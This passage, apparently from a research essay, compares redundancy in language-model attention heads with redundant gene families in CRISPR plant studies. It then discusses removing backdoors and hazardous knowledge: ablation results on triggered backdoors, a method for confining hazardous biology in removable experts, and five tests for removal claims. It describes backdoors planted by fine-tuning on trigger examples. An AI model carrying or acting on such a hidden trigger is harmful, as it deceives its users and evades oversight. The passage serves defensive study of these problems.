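Its main limitation is that the analyst has to supply the primary set. A partial set can be enough, since a single name mover gave a result of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the result to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

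Self-repair also makes the primary set harder to find by ablation. Measuring direct effects, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem only for heads that write the answer.

### Editing several members of a gene family

Geneticists face the same problem when a paralog masks the effect of a knockout. CRISPR editing uses a short guide RNA to lead a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Paralogs often have similar sequences, so one guide can direct the enzyme to several of them.

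*Managing Trait Trade-Offs in Tomato Breeding Through Genome Editing* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large screen of this kind. Researchers used a library of 15,804 guides aimed at several members of the same gene families to produce about 1,300 lines of tomato plants. Some lines had changes in fruit development, flavour, nutrient uptake or responses to disease, which revealed functions that redundancy had masked.

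Anfang, Haj Yahya and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting redundant gene families*, did something similar in the small plant *Arabidopsis*, targeting 707 genes related to nutrient transport. Two of the genes help roots take up sulfate. Losing either one alone has little visible effect, but plants that lost both grew poorly. By contrast, losing the iron transporter *IRT1* alone makes the plant visibly short of iron, and plants edited in both *IRT1* and a second iron transporter, *IRT2*, looked much the same. *IRT2* was a reasonable candidate because it belongs to the same family, but it wasn't a backup for *IRT1*.

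Removing a whole set of paralogs can be costly when each also has a job of its own. Gaarslev, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete functional divergence drives MADS-box gene synergy during floral development in tomato*, studied three related genes:

| Genes lost | Effect on the tomato plant |
|---|---|
| *J2* | Fruit no longer detaches at the usual joint |
| *EJ2* | Longer sepals (the leaf-like parts around the flower) |
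| *LIN* | More flowers in each cluster |
| *J2* and *EJ2* | Strongly branched flower clusters, plus the effects of losing each gene |
| *LIN* and either of the others | Weakly branched clusters |
| All three | Cauliflower-like tissue instead of flowers |

Losing any one of the three genes causes little branching, because all three help prevent it, though *LIN* contributes less than the other two. A breeder who wants fruit without the joint can delete *J2*, but deleting all three genes to eliminate redundancy would leave no fruit. Chae and colleagues therefore recommend choosing carefully which paralogs to disrupt and how many.

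The same caution applies to attention heads, because several of the backup name movers also have other functions. An engineer also can't rely on similar weights to identify backups, the way a guide RNA can target genes with similar sequences, and has to test each candidate by intervention.

Editing every cell can kill or sterilise a plant, so Anfang and colleagues also built tools that edit only chosen tissues. Disrupting the sulfate transporters in just the outer layers of the root was enough to stunt growth. The nearest equivalent in a model would be to ablate heads only on prompts where the unwanted behaviour might occur. That would leave other tasks unaffected, but it would require recognising those prompts and would leave the heads' weights in place.

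### What this implies for backdoors and harmful tendencies

If several heads could carry out a harmful behaviour, the behaviour could survive the deletion of some of them, as name copying does. Its survival would not show that training had favoured resistance to deletion, or that the model was defending the behaviour. A small effect from ablating one head would not rule out that head's involvement either.

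The most direct evidence on unwanted structures concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a model on examples that contain the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attend equally to all earlier positions lowered the backdoors' success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger type. A strong backup would have prevented so large a drop. The attacks that still succeeded might have depended on backups, or on components that never needed the altered head.

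*SafeSeek* (2026) reports that removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disabled a backdoor while preserving the model's general abilities. It suggests that backdoor fine-tuning had created specialised components, separate from those used for reasoning and knowledge. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that, in several models, triggers give certain heads unusually consistent attention patterns, which could help engineers choose a primary set of heads.

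These results suggest that planted backdoors can be fairly compact and have little effective backup. The results may not apply to a tendency that develops throughout training and shares components with useful abilities. *Gotta Catch them all*, the sycophancy study discussed earlier, describes three heads as backups for one another, but its evidence for compensation is weak.

The concern that harmful tendencies have hidden backups therefore rests mostly on extrapolation from name copying and induction. A broad tendency might be more redundant than those behaviors, with many routes to the output, which would make it harder to remove. But there are also reasons to expect less redundancy. Self-repair on the name task was weaker in the larger models tested, and a search for a compact backup of the animacy circuit found almost none.

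### Confining the unwanted part before removing it

Developers can try to stop backups from forming, rather than search for them later, by leaving the relevant text out of the training data or by confining what the model learns from it to known weights. Both methods require identifying that text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that identified 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

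Confinement works better than filtering when the classifier misses some text, because the reserved weights absorb much of that text. In Shilov and colleagues' tests with Spanish, the share that leaked into the other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to memorised passages. In its simplified mathematical model, one group of neurons learns only from the memorised passage and the rest learn from everything else. Deleting that group should remove the passage without removing what the model learned from other text.

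Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the approach to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Their method, REX, deliberately duplicates parts of the model, makes the copies specialise and then deletes them:

1. Count how often each expert processes hazardous text and general text. Copy the experts with the largest excess for hazardous text, and weaken the originals.
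2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts, with the copies switched off.
3. During this training, push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
4. Delete the copies, then apply a light round of conventional unlearning to what remains.

The last step is necessary because some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts, and some is in parts that the training never changes, such as the attention heads. Moving knowledge after training is therefore less complete than keeping it in one place from the start.

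Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, before and after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text:

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2%, so the conventional method lost most of its effect, while REX kept most of its own. The test may overstate REX's robustness, though. The procedure reattaches the removable experts during further training, where they can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returns, and deletes them again before release. Outsiders who fine-tune the released model would not have these experts.

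Confinement seems the better choice when developers know in advance what they want to remove and can label enough of it. Hazardous biology suits this approach because developers can identify the relevant text by its topic. A tendency to flatter or deceive is harder to confine, since the text that teaches it may be unlabeled and spread throughout the training data. An attacker's backdoor is also hard to confine unless developers find some of the poisoned examples. In these cases, engineers will probably still have to search the trained model.

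### Tests for a claim of removal

A claim that engineers have removed a behaviour should pass at least five tests:

1. *The behaviour is gone from varied prompts.* Testers should rephrase the request, supply helpful context and, for a backdoor, try variations on the trigger. If the removal is an ablation, they should repeat it with different replacement values, or across a range of doses as Ahmad and colleagues did.
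2. *A second search finds no backup.* Testers should treat the deleted parts as the primary set, look for components whose effect has grown, and compare that growth with what follows the removal of matched random sets. If some components stand out, testers should add them to the set and search again. The intact-model measurements can be reused, so each further round costs about half as much as the first.
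3. *No remaining component can restore the behaviour.* Testers can run the edited model on a harmless prompt and insert the outputs that single components, then small groups, produce on a prompt that used to trigger the behaviour. This can expose an OR gate that single removals miss.
4. *The behaviour doesn't return unusually easily.* Testers should train the edited model further, using text in several formats, and compare it with a model that never had the behaviour. They should do this on the version that outsiders will receive, without any removable parts.
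5. *The rest of the model still works.* Testers should check unrelated text and any other jobs of the deleted parts, with random deletions of the same size for comparison. They should also look beyond the abilities they expect to suffer. When researchers disabled two paralogs to make tomatoes sweeter, Chae and colleagues note, fruit weight and yield held up, but the plants produced fewer and lighter seeds.

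The fourth test is the most expensive because it may require training a second model from scratch. For the largest models, developers will probably have to run the test on smaller versions trained with the same data and methods, then check how the result changes with size.
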